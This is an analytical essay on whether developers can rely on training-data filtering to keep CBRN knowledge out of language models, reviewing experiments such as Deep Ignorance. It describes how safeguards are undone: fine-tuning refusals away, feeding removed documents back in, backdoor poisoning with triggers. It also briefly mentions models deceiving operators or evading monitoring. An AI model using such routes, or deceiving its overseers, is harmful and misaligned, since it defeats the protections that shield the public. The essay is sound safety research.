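# Data-level interventions as a safety measure for frontier AI models: the case for and against relying on them

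## What data-level interventions are and what it means to rely on them

A data-level intervention is a change that a developer makes to an AI model's training data to make the model safer. The developer can remove, rewrite, label or add material, or screen the data for material that someone else has planted. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Nearly everything they can do comes from what that text contained, so a model trained without the literature on dangerous viruses should be of little help to someone who wants to grow one.

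Developers have filtered web text for abuse and toxicity for years, and Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most of the leading laboratories now run some basic filter for safety. The newer proposal is to rely heavily on such measures, above all to prevent models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Whether they are reliable enough for this depends a good deal on who the adversary is and what other safeguards the developer has.

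### Where data enters training

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer cuts a huge corpus of web pages, code and papers into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts the model's parameters, also called its weights, so that it predicts each token better from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to be maximised, averaged over the corpus, as

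$$\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The formula has no term for danger. A bread recipe and a protocol for culturing a pathogen enter it in exactly the same way, so at this stage the choice of corpus is the main handle a developer has on what the model learns.

Many developers then run a shorter stage, called midtraining or annealing, on selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and the final stages that mixes more specialised material (code, mathematics, text formatted as instructions) into general text. Selected data can also contain a higher share of hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the same filter for biological-weapons topics over both corpora, and it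 removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses a far smaller collection of example prompts with good answers. The model learns to predict the answer given the prompt. This teaches it to follow instructions, and developers include examples of polite refusal at this stage. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model attempts tasks and a reward signal scores the attempts. The signal may come from people who compare two answers, from another model that applies written principles, or from an automatic check such as a test suite for code. The developer still picks the tasks and the scoring, but the model generates most of the text it learns from, so there is little for a document filter to sort.

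Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, midtrained it in two rounds, and then used reinforcement learning on more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The company filtered harmful content and personal information out of the pretraining data and put its safety examples in SFT and reinforcement learning. Finally, it merged several specialist models into one by training on signals from them, so other models were also a source of training data.

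The stage of the intervention also affects how expensive it is to fix. A developer who finds a gap in a pretraining filter after training can close it properly only by pretraining again, whereas a check that runs alongside a finished model can be changed overnight.

### Four kinds of intervention

The most direct data-level intervention is to remove knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about CBRN weapons from a corpus at Anthropic and trained models from scratch on the rest. Researchers doing this kind of work distinguish the forget domain, which the model should be bad at, from the retain domain, which the filter should leave intact. Rathi and Radford, for instance, tried to make models bad at medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. The two domains usually overlap because much of the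 relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of pathogen research, which a model needs in order to help with vaccines.

A developer can also remove or add text to shape a model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, leaving out research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its overseers or cheat on its reward, in the hope of making the model less able and less inclined to do these things. Some researchers have tagged the start of each pretraining document to mark its quality, then used the tags to steer the model towards higher-quality text. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained this way still learns the harmful material, which a user might then draw out.

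Screening can also target data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in training data so that the trained model gains a behaviour the attacker wants. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, the Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers that check each uploaded dataset for harmful patterns or for instructions meant to weaken the model's safeguards. The company can then drop the suspect items, pass them to a human reviewer or reject the whole dataset.

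Finally, a developer or researcher can control who obtains dangerous data. This limits what an attacker could later train on and leaves the developer's own corpus unchanged. A mild example is WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its creators also collected 24,453 biology papers related to the questions, which they release only to people who register. O'Brien and colleagues likewise withheld the documents that their filter had removed. They note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they believe that good data, more than computing power, may become the bottleneck for someone trying to restore removed knowledge to a model. Controlling access can also help legitimate users. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit laboratory that co-ran the study, proposes that a company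 could train a hosted model without dual-use knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database of it.

### How a filter works

Most of these measures are forms of data filtering. A scorer rates how likely each item of training data is to belong to the forget domain, and the developer removes every item that scores above a chosen threshold.

Scorers vary widely in how much compute they need. O'Brien and colleagues began with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. In one version of their pipeline, any document containing at least two of these terms went to a small language model trained to tell biothreat-related text from ordinary biology. String matching alone settled about nine documents in ten, so filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. Chen and colleagues' most accurate scorer, a large model with written instructions, needed too much compute to run over the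 entire corpus, so they used a much smaller one.

A filter's recall is the share of dangerous items it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it removes. Lowering the threshold for removal raises both, so improving one rate risks worsening the other. If a million documents include a thousand dangerous ones, a filter with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate removes 980 dangerous documents and leaves 20. It also removes 49,950 harmless ones, which make up about 98% of the discarded documents. Because dangerous text is rare, even a good filter discards mostly harmless text. That loss can be acceptable when the corpus is enormous, but it is less acceptable if the discarded harmless text contains most of what the model would have learned about immunology.

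A filter's false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless documents it was tested on. O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of about 98% for the blocklist on test sets. They do not state a false-positive rate, but their other figures imply one of roughly 54% on one set and 69% on the other. These rates mostly reflect the choice of test documents. Many were ordinary biology papers, and the second set added web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Over the whole pretraining corpus, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents, including both dangerous and harmless ones, so its false-positive rate there cannot be much above 8%.

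The choice of threshold also affects how much data is removed. With the small language model as a second stage, a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, and a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%.

Recall deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a developer can measure it only on dangerous documents that somebody has already found and labelled. O'Brien and colleagues started from labelled examples that were almost all scientific papers. The same facts can turn up in a lecture transcript or an exam question, so they had a model rewrite papers into those forms. Chen and colleagues tested their scorers on documents written by a language model. The scorer that did best on this test did not help when they added it as a second step in real filtering. The resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that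 real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### What developers can do instead, or as well

The main alternatives do not change the pretraining corpus. Refusal training uses SFT and reinforcement learning to teach a model to decline harmful requests. It also works through data, so the distinction between it and data-level intervention is partly a convention. The Frontier Model Forum classifies the two by purpose, grouping filtering with methods that limit what a model can do and refusal training with methods that shape how it responds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often forms a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in place underneath. Inference-time safeguards act while the model is in use, mainly through classifiers that check inputs and outputs and block harmful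 ones. Evaluation measures what a model can do and will do, before and after release, and a post-training audit looks for unwanted behaviour in the finished model by questioning it or inspecting its internals. Neither prevents anything by itself, but without them a developer cannot know whether the filter worked. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that developers relied more on safeguards applied after deployment than on methods that limit capability, because they could implement and assess the safeguards more reliably.

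### Four threats

Users of a hosted model can reach it only through the developer's interface, so the developer can read the traffic, block answers, close accounts and fix weaknesses quickly. The model's lack of dangerous knowledge is a backstop if a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its refusals, succeeds. EleutherAI argues that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomber even if it never refuses. However, the user can still paste the missing documents into the prompt or let the model search for them. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with such a search tool could use it without the model. That is fair for looking things up, but the model may also help the user understand and apply what the search returns.

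Someone who holds the weights faces none of those controls, whether they downloaded an open model or stole the weights of a hosted one. They can delete the classifiers, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples may be enough to fine-tune the refusals away. The developer can't recall the copies. The only safeguards left are those built into the weights themselves, which is the strongest argument for removing knowledge from the model. Such a safeguard is judged by its tamper resistance, meaning how much computing power, data and skill it takes to undo it.

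Someone who plants data attacks through the training corpus, so screening the corpus is the direct defence. Planted text is harder to screen out than virology papers because a poisoner, unlike a scientist writing about viruses, has every reason to make the text look ordinary. Evaluation may not help much either, if nobody testing the model happens to use the trigger.

The remaining threat comes from the model itself, which may behave badly without any outsider, for example by deceiving its operators or pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it. The developer then has to change an inclination, and it is far from obvious which documents produce it. O'Brien and colleagues, comparing their results with less encouraging work on toxic text, conjecture that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small subset of documents, but not for propensities, which can emerge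 without any such knowledge. Although this is a conjecture, good evidence that filtering works for bioweapons knowledge should not be treated as evidence that it works for deception.

### Three degrees of reliance

When a developer says that data filtering "contributes to safety", the claim could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The filter may be the only safeguard. Few developers would choose this for a hosted model, and the Frontier Model Forum advises against using filtering in isolation. With an open-weight model, it can happen without the developer choosing it, because someone who downloads the model can remove the other safeguards. The filter must then withstand the strongest attacker of concern, and missing 20 documents in a thousand could matter a great deal.

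A data filter may instead be one of several safeguards. The requirements are then much lower: it has to be cheap, do little damage to the retain domain, and stop some attempts that would otherwise get through. How much protection it adds depends on whether the attempts it misses also get past the other safeguards. Two safeguards that each miss one attempt in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if the same attempts defeat both. So the useful evidence comes from testing the safeguards together, against an attacker who knows that both are there.

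The most demanding use of filtering is as the main ground for claiming that a model is safe to release, even if other safeguards are in place. Developers and regulators increasingly present such claims as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system poses an acceptable level of risk. A safety case based on filtering would be an argument from inability: the model cannot do the harmful thing, so it matters less who asks. Someone has to show that the finished model lacks the capability, not just that the filter ran, and, if the weights are public, that the model still lacks it after serious attempts to restore it. Reflection filtered Beam's pretraining data, but the filter is one layer in its argument for limited risk, which rests on assessments of the finished model in four areas (biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control), supported by outside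 testing.

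## The arguments for and against, and what each assumes

Most people who favour filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data reason from three premises:

1. Nobody can talk a model into giving away knowledge it never acquired.
2. Every copy of the weights has the same gap, so the protection survives theft and publication.
3. Filtering costs little compared with the training run.

Proponents conclude that developers should filter training data, and some add that developers can rely on filtering more than on safeguards added after training. Their premises support the first claim much better than the second. Filtering is worth doing if it takes few resources and helps a little, but relying on it requires that the dangerous knowledge be absent from the model and stay absent.

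An early forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, made a modest case for filtering. It claimed only that filtering would force a malicious actor to train an advanced model, or to obtain the weights of one and fine-tune them, either of which would take know-how, money and time. The post predicted that safety-minded developers would start filtering voluntarily and that others would follow once standard tools existed. It also suggested that filtering would be an easy first target for regulating training data.

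### From missing documents to missing ability

Rathi and Radford describe safeguards that leave dangerous knowledge in the weights as a cat-and-mouse game, in which developers fix one jailbreak and attackers look for the next. Removing the knowledge is meant to end this cycle of fixes and new attacks.

The doubtful step is the one from missing documents to missing ability. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a developer draws a set of harmful documents $\mathcal{D}_H$ independently of the safe ones and trains only on the safe ones. Then

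$$I(\mathcal{D}_H; \Theta) = 0$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the trained parameters and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one can learn about one quantity by looking at the other. The weights contain no trace of those particular documents. They may still contain a good deal about the subject, because safe documents can teach much of what a harmful task requires. In a real corpus even the independence is questionable, since ordinary papers cite and summarise dangerous ones.

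Evidence from image generators is discouraging. The models in *No Safe Dose* (2026) still produced some unsafe images when their training set contained none that the safety filter had labelled unsafe. When the training images were real rather than synthetic, 23.1% of the outputs were unsafe, and using a different filter did not eliminate the problem. Images may be an unusually hard case, though, because a generator can presumably combine harmless elements into an unsafe image, whereas nobody can work out the result of a particular virology experiment from unrelated facts.

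### Copies of the weights

Anyone who obtains the model's weights also gets the gap in its knowledge, but the gap protects people only if it is hard to fill. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on biothreat-related text, and they admit that the number of training steps a model withstands is a poor measure of safety. An attacker equipped to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at very little extra cost, so the attacker's main obstacle is getting the data to train on.

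*Removing Information Content* raises a technical doubt about these comparisons. Two sets of parameters can give identical outputs yet respond differently to further training. The paper reports that a low-compute change to the *Deep Ignorance* models' parameters, which leaves their outputs the same, can erase or reverse the filtered models' apparent advantage. Slow relearning alone is therefore weak evidence that missing knowledge is what slows the attacker down.

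O'Brien (2026), who led *Deep Ignorance*, has also become more cautious. He worries that the study was "too rosy" and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. In his view, filtering prevents learning during pretraining, which is a real achievement. But he thinks it is not enough, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or paste it into the prompt. A robust safeguard would stop the model from learning the material later or reasoning about it in context. He thinks this needs new science and that scaling up known techniques will not achieve it.

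### How cheap filtering is

The claim about cost holds up best, at least for computing power. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and a scorer with $n$ parameters needs about $2n$ for each token it reads. If the scorer reads a fraction $f$ of the corpus, filtering adds

$$\frac{2nfD}{6ND} = \frac{fn}{3N}$$

of the training compute. For a scorer with a billion parameters that reads everything, and a model with 300 billion, this comes to about 0.1%. The share falls as models grow, as long as a small scorer remains good enough.

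The formula leaves out the cost of testing whether the filter works. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and compared them at a range of thresholds. Few developers could do that with a frontier model, so most would have to choose the threshold using small models and hope the result carries over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering an effective mitigation for some capabilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties.

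### What a good filter leaves and what it takes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, or 1.5 billion tokens, is hazardous. A filter with 95% recall would remove 1.425 billion of these tokens and leave 75 million. If its false-positive rate were 1%, it would also remove about 150 billion harmless tokens.

The 75 million remaining tokens would fill 750 books of 100,000 tokens each. The model learns little that is dangerous if they repeat the same few introductory facts, but if they include the one thorough protocol, a filter with 95% recall has still missed the text it was meant to remove.

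The harmless text that a weapons filter removes is only 1% of the corpus, but most of it comes from related sciences rather than evenly from every subject, where the loss would go unnoticed. If biology and chemistry make up 2% of the corpus, or 300 billion tokens, and all the false positives fall there, the filter deletes half of the training text in those two subjects.

### Entanglement with ordinary science

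The main objection to filtering is that much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did damage mainly in chemistry and biology. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has said the company decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons partly because it would probably remove useful science.

Advocates answer that careful engineering can reduce the loss. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents their two-stage filter removed with other scientific text that the blocklist had flagged but the second-stage classifier had cleared. The model therefore kept most of its exposure to biology. A co-author has since said that extra general biology text made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

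How well data filtering works must vary by subject. Developers of biological foundation models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, can separate dangerous data from the rest fairly cleanly. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Hacking is much harder to separate from programming. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyber-related data while trying to keep general coding skill. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that the score on the company's own cyber benchmark, which nobody outside the company had verified, fell only from 90.5% to 81.0%.

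### Working it out or looking it up

A capable model might reconstruct what the filter removed. A reader of O'Brien's forum announcement of *Deep Ignorance* pointed out that someone could avoid the word "bomb" and ask for a compact device that releases a lot of energy quickly. A model that knows general physics and chemistry well might then work out the rest, and the developer could prevent this only by removing that knowledge too or by making the model worse at solving problems. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post, similarly argues that a sufficiently capable model will learn dangerous facts from mislabelled documents that the filter let through, if those facts help to predict the text.

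Not all knowledge can be reconstructed in this way. General principles explain much of why a fuel burns, but they are much less useful for predicting which mutation will change a virus's behaviour, which researchers usually discover by experiment. The objection is therefore stronger for some weapons than for others, and it should get stronger as models become better at research. O'Brien himself expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as capabilities improve. The trend has gone the other way in the small models tested so far. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites Rathi and Radford's result that filtering reduced performance in the domain being filtered out more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. These models are far too small to do original research, so the result is only weak evidence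 about frontier models that can.

Looking up missing information takes less ability than working it out. A model with a search tool can fetch documents that were left out of its training data, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this limits what any change to training can guarantee. O'Brien's team had replied that a person with such a tool could use it without the model, but he withdrew that argument in autumn 2026. He writes that he knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of AI agents that automate his experiments.

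### A safeguard fixed at training time

When biologists decide that a technique is more dangerous than they had thought, the developer can update a classifier, but it cannot change a filter it has already applied to a model's training data. This clearly favours classifiers for hosted models, although the developer can also correct the filter for its next model.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer update either the classifiers or the data filtering in released copies, so classifiers lose the advantage of being easier to update. The effects of the filtering, including its mistakes, remain in every copy.

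### Whether working safeguards make filtering redundant

In a 2026 forum debate about Wei's account, one participant combined these objections into an argument that filtering is redundant. Suppose a developer had a perfect filter that kept the targeted knowledge out of the weights, left harmless knowledge intact, and could not be undone by prompting or fine-tuning. The model could still find the missing knowledge through web search and reason about it in context. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to use such material or monitor it during use. If those safeguards work, they would also protect a model trained on unfiltered data, so the filter would be unnecessary.

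The argument does show that filtering can't replace safeguards at inference time for a model with tools. It does not show that filtering adds nothing, because real safeguards work only some of the time. What matters is how often both fail on the same attempt:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{classifier fails}) \times P(\text{filter fails} \mid \text{classifier fails})$$

Suppose a classifier fails against 5% of dangerous attempts and a filter fails against 20%. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time, so the filter cuts successful attacks by four fifths. If every attempt that beats the classifier also beats the filter, both fail 5% of the time and the filter adds no protection. If someone steals the weights and runs the model without the classifier, 20% of attempts succeed, whereas nearly all might succeed without the filter.

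The realistic end of the range depends on the kind of attempt. Disguising a question may get it past a classifier but won't supply a fact the model lacks, so the filter and the classifier should fail close to independently in such cases. The redundancy argument is correct when an attacker provides documents containing the fact, because this gets past the filter every time and leaves only the classifier to stop the attempt.

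Repeatedly rewording a question also works much less well against a data filter than against a classifier, because rewording doesn't supply a fact the model lacks. Suppose that each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier. After 50 tries, the chance that at least one has succeeded is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. If the developer notices the attempts, it can close the account well before the fiftieth.

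The other main reply to the redundancy argument is that filtering still limits misuse if the model is stolen. Supporters of this reply tend to overlook that a thief can connect the stolen model to a search engine just as the developer can. The 20% in the example is realistic only if it already includes attempts made with tools. If the missing material is easy to find online, the true figure might be close to 100%, and the filter would do little to limit misuse of the stolen copy. Filtering helps most when the material is scarce, scattered or hard to recognise.

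How much theft matters to the argument depends on how likely it is. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard for models with dangerous capabilities shortly before announcing that it was applying the corresponding protections. The standard no longer required Anthropic to protect model weights from theft by employees with access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt doubted this because outsiders do not know how many employees have such access. If a developer cannot promise to stop theft by its own insiders, a safeguard that stays with the weights is worth having even for a model the developer never intends to publish.

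One participant in the debate raised the possibility of using filtering to keep a model from committing sabotage or evading its developer's monitoring. These behaviors may depend more on what the model can do unaided than on what it can look up. If so, the redundancy argument about weapons does not apply to them, though filtering may still not prevent them.

### A second model for registered scientists

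A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* suggested in the same debate that developers could avoid much of the dispute over dual-use science by not giving everyone the same model. A developer would pretrain and midtrain one model on filtered data, then split it into two branches. The general branch would go through the usual post-training and serve more than 99% of users, perhaps with enough biology for a first-year doctoral student. The developer would continue pretraining the second branch on the removed data and other sensitive material, and offer it only to people who had registered in advance, such as professional biologists.

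The proposal assumes that a small group of scientists gets most of the benefit from dual-use knowledge, and that the danger comes mainly from the general public. It also needs a way to check who is a scientist, and a malicious biologist with a real university post would presumably pass that check.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* objects that training separate filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier model would be prohibitively expensive. Branching avoids most of this expense because both versions share their pretraining, but each still needs its own post-training and evaluation. The number of versions also grows quickly. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* counts $2^N$ possible versions for $N$ categories of dangerous knowledge, so four categories would require sixteen.

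This proposal is also in some tension with the case for tamper resistance. The second branch is practical only if a filtered model can readily learn the missing subject when the developer supplies the data. But then an attacker with the weights and comparable data can also teach it the subject. Both arguments can hold only if the developer has data or computing power that attackers lack, which is why control over the removed documents matters so much.

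Gradient routing is another way to produce several versions of a model. It directs what the model learns from chosen data into a designated part of the network, which the developer can later delete. Anthropic and AE Studio tested a form of this called GRAM, which adds a group of extra neurons for each category of dual-use knowledge. For example, when the training text is about virology, only the virology group learns from it. With four categories, a single training run produced a model with sixteen possible configurations. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore with a small amount of malicious data. But the researchers judged ability by how well the models predicted text, not by performance on real tasks, and Anthropic has not used the method in any production model.

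Both approaches leave the developer with a complete set of weights that contains the dangerous knowledge, and a thief would presumably target that copy. The general branch is protected on its own, so the developer could publish it and keep the other under tighter security. This may be the best use of the idea.

### What evidence would settle the disputes

Researchers need harder tests than factual recall to assess whether models can infer knowledge that was filtered out of their training data. They would need to give indirect questions and long tasks to filtered and unfiltered models that are otherwise alike, at several sizes. If the performance gap shrinks as the models get better at reasoning, capable models are probably reconstructing what the filter removed. The objection that models can infer the missing knowledge would be much weaker if the gap persisted at frontier scale.

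To test for entanglement, it is useful to plot the loss of dangerous ability against the loss of neighbouring science across many thresholds. If a crude filter failed to separate the subjects, that would not prove they are inseparable. The co-author who proposed the two branches raised this point about Wei's account, asking whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages, whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The co-author also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work.

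Whether the protection lasts in a copied model depends on the money and expertise available to whoever has the copy. A convincing test would give the weights to a skilled team with search tools and a realistic budget, and record how much the team spent to restore a useful capability, including on finding the data.

Testing the redundancy argument requires two experiments. The first would give people without specialist training the same demanding but harmless proxy tasks and the same tools, with half using a filtered model and half an unfiltered one. If both groups did equally well, it would mean that looking things up makes up for the missing knowledge. The second would run the same attacks against a classifier alone, a filter alone and the two together. The share of attacks that beat both would replace the invented 1% and 5% with a measurement.

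The value of being able to update a safeguard can be estimated from developers' records. Developers could publish how often they discover serious gaps after training, how long it takes to close each one with a classifier, and how many a better filter would have prevented.

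## Pretraining experiments that remove dangerous documents

The cleanest way to test filtering is to train two models that differ only in whether their corpus included the dangerous documents. Few groups can afford this, but two published such experiments in August 2025, both using the WMDP benchmark to measure the result. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and released nearly everything except the documents they had removed. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, published a much shorter account that gives the size of their models only as "medium". O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger effect, though much of the difference comes from how the effect is calculated.

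### Building the *Deep Ignorance* filter

The filter started from the 24,453 biology papers that WMDP's creators had collected, along with 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast. O'Brien and colleagues set some of these aside for testing, gave the remaining 15,231 biothreat papers to a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and told it to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, the same model judged whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. The researchers then discarded terms that are common throughout biology and kept those for which biothreat papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. The terms on the resulting blocklist still vary in how closely they relate to biological risk. A random sample includes "filoviruses" and "virological surveillance", but also "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells.

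The blocklist flagged slightly more of the annealing documents (9.36%) than of the pretraining documents (8.42%). The second stage was a small text classifier, ModernBERT, which the team fine-tuned on 198,184 examples. Some of these were web pages that the blocklist had flagged and Llama had then labelled, so they resembled the text the classifier would have to process. The classifier processed long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the low threshold of 0.0105.

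The team's "strong filter" uses only the blocklist, removing every document it flags in both pretraining and annealing. Their "weak filter" does the same in pretraining, so it too removes a twelfth of the pretraining documents. In annealing, the weak filter uses both the blocklist and the classifier, and replaces the 4.96% of documents it removes with other scientific text.

The version of the filter that used the most compute, which applies both stages to all the data, took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. Training the model took $3.14 \times 10^{22}$, so filtering added 0.83%. Having Llama write extra training examples for the classifier accounted for about half of that. Scanning the corpus took about 0.25% of the training compute, and a developer who already had a classifier would need little more than this.

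Nobody measured the filter's accuracy on the real corpus, because that would have required labelling a great many documents. The team looked at random samples instead. In these, the annealing documents that the two-stage filter wrongly removed included an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting his code from reverse engineering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, cites a precision of 44% (the share of flagged documents that belong to the forget domain) as a sign that good labels are hard to get at scale. That figure is a poor estimate for the corpus, because it describes the blocklist alone, on a test set with a high share of biology documents. The general complaint still seems fair, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that better filters could remove much less.

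### What the filtered models lost

All the models had the same architecture and training settings, and each trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and most of the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of instructions. The researchers included more science than the recipe they were following because they wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP, so that filtering would have some capability to remove. Once that model had passed 50% on the biology questions, they used the rest of their compute to train filtered versions. The filtered models went through their smaller corpora slightly more than once to reach the same number of tokens.

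On WMDP's 1,273 four-choice biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%. The strong filter lowered this to 39.9% and the weak filter to 41.2%. Random guessing would score 25%.

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. O'Brien and colleagues averaged scores on four tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; two tests of common sense; and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%. They write that they were surprised to lose so little after removing about a tenth of the data, and now think developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

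I would be a mistake to conclude that the weak filter improved the model.

Nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, which rose from 47.1% to 54.1%, and it is hard to see how removing virology would help a model finish a sentence. LAMBADA scores rose another 8 to 10 points when the team briefly trained two of the models on multiple-choice questions, so they evidently change a lot for reasons unrelated to biology. The released suite has one model for each filter setting, so there is no way to tell how much two identical runs would differ. MMLU scores varied less, at 44.9% without filtering, 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one. The weak filter may have done less damage because of the replacement science, but it also removed about half as much annealing text, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

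Broad averages can also hide damage to related sciences, since only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to the filtered material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured such damage directly. As a baseline for a different method, they removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then measured the loss on correct answers, which is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability. Filtering raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.39 on medical questions and by 0.30 to 0.49 on biology questions, roughly a quarter to a third as much, and barely changed it elsewhere. Their filter was much coarser than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the pattern is what one would expect of dual-use subjects.

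The *Deep Ignorance* scores also show that filtering hid knowledge no better than circuit breaking, which developers can apply to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity. It did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on a harder format, and both had similarly small effects on general ability. The advantage that O'Brien and colleagues claim for filtering appears when someone fine-tunes the models.

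### Right answers without the knowledge

A model can do well on WMDP without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, only seven points below their unfiltered model. They also found that three larger models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time when shown the answer options without the questions. A filtered model that scores 40% might therefore know a fair amount of biology, or it might know almost none and be good at spotting which answer looks right.

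They dealt with this in two ways. First, they dropped the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. On those 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered model 34.7%, and the weakly filtered model 33.9%. On the full test, the weakly filtered model beat chance by 16.2 points, and about 10 of those points came from the 405 dropped questions.

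The second was a cloze format. The researchers gave the model only the question, computed the probability it assigned to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. On the other 1,076, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the weakly filtered one 26.8% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%.

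The claim that filtering brings the model close to chance rests on the cloze scores. On the multiple-choice questions that remained after the first check, the filtered models still scored about nine points above chance. The cloze format is also very hard for small models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much better-trained model of similar size, fell from 72.4% on the full test to 46.3% on the cloze version. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze version, so a filtered model that scores near chance could still have some partial knowledge.

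There is also reason to doubt that all 405 dropped questions were bad. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes picking the odd one out from using the options to infer the question, which requires real knowledge of the subject. The strong filter cut accuracy on the dropped questions from 73.3% to 49.1%, a much bigger fall than on the remaining questions. If the models had answered the dropped questions purely by tricks of wording, removing biology from the training data should not have made so much difference.

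The filter might have removed examples of exam questions and left the model unfamiliar with the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after applying the blocklist to them. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed just under ten. This is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge, not just exam practice.

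The team also had another language model rewrite the biothreat papers with false information and mixed the results into the annealing data. They expected WMDP scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when it was wrong, made the models more attentive to biological concepts and so better at guessing. If false biology can raise a WMDP score, a difference of a few points is weak evidence about which facts a model has learned.

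### Anthropic's scorers

Chen and colleagues had a broader target, CBRN weapons as a whole, and began by comparing ways to find the relevant documents. The method that needed the least compute counted names from a list of worrying substances and agents. A slightly more elaborate one scored documents by their words and pairs of words. A third used a "canary" model specialised in CBRN text. If the canary predicted a document much more easily than an ordinary model did, the document was probably about weapons. They also used language models to assess documents, either by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules or by fine-tuning a far smaller model on labelled examples.

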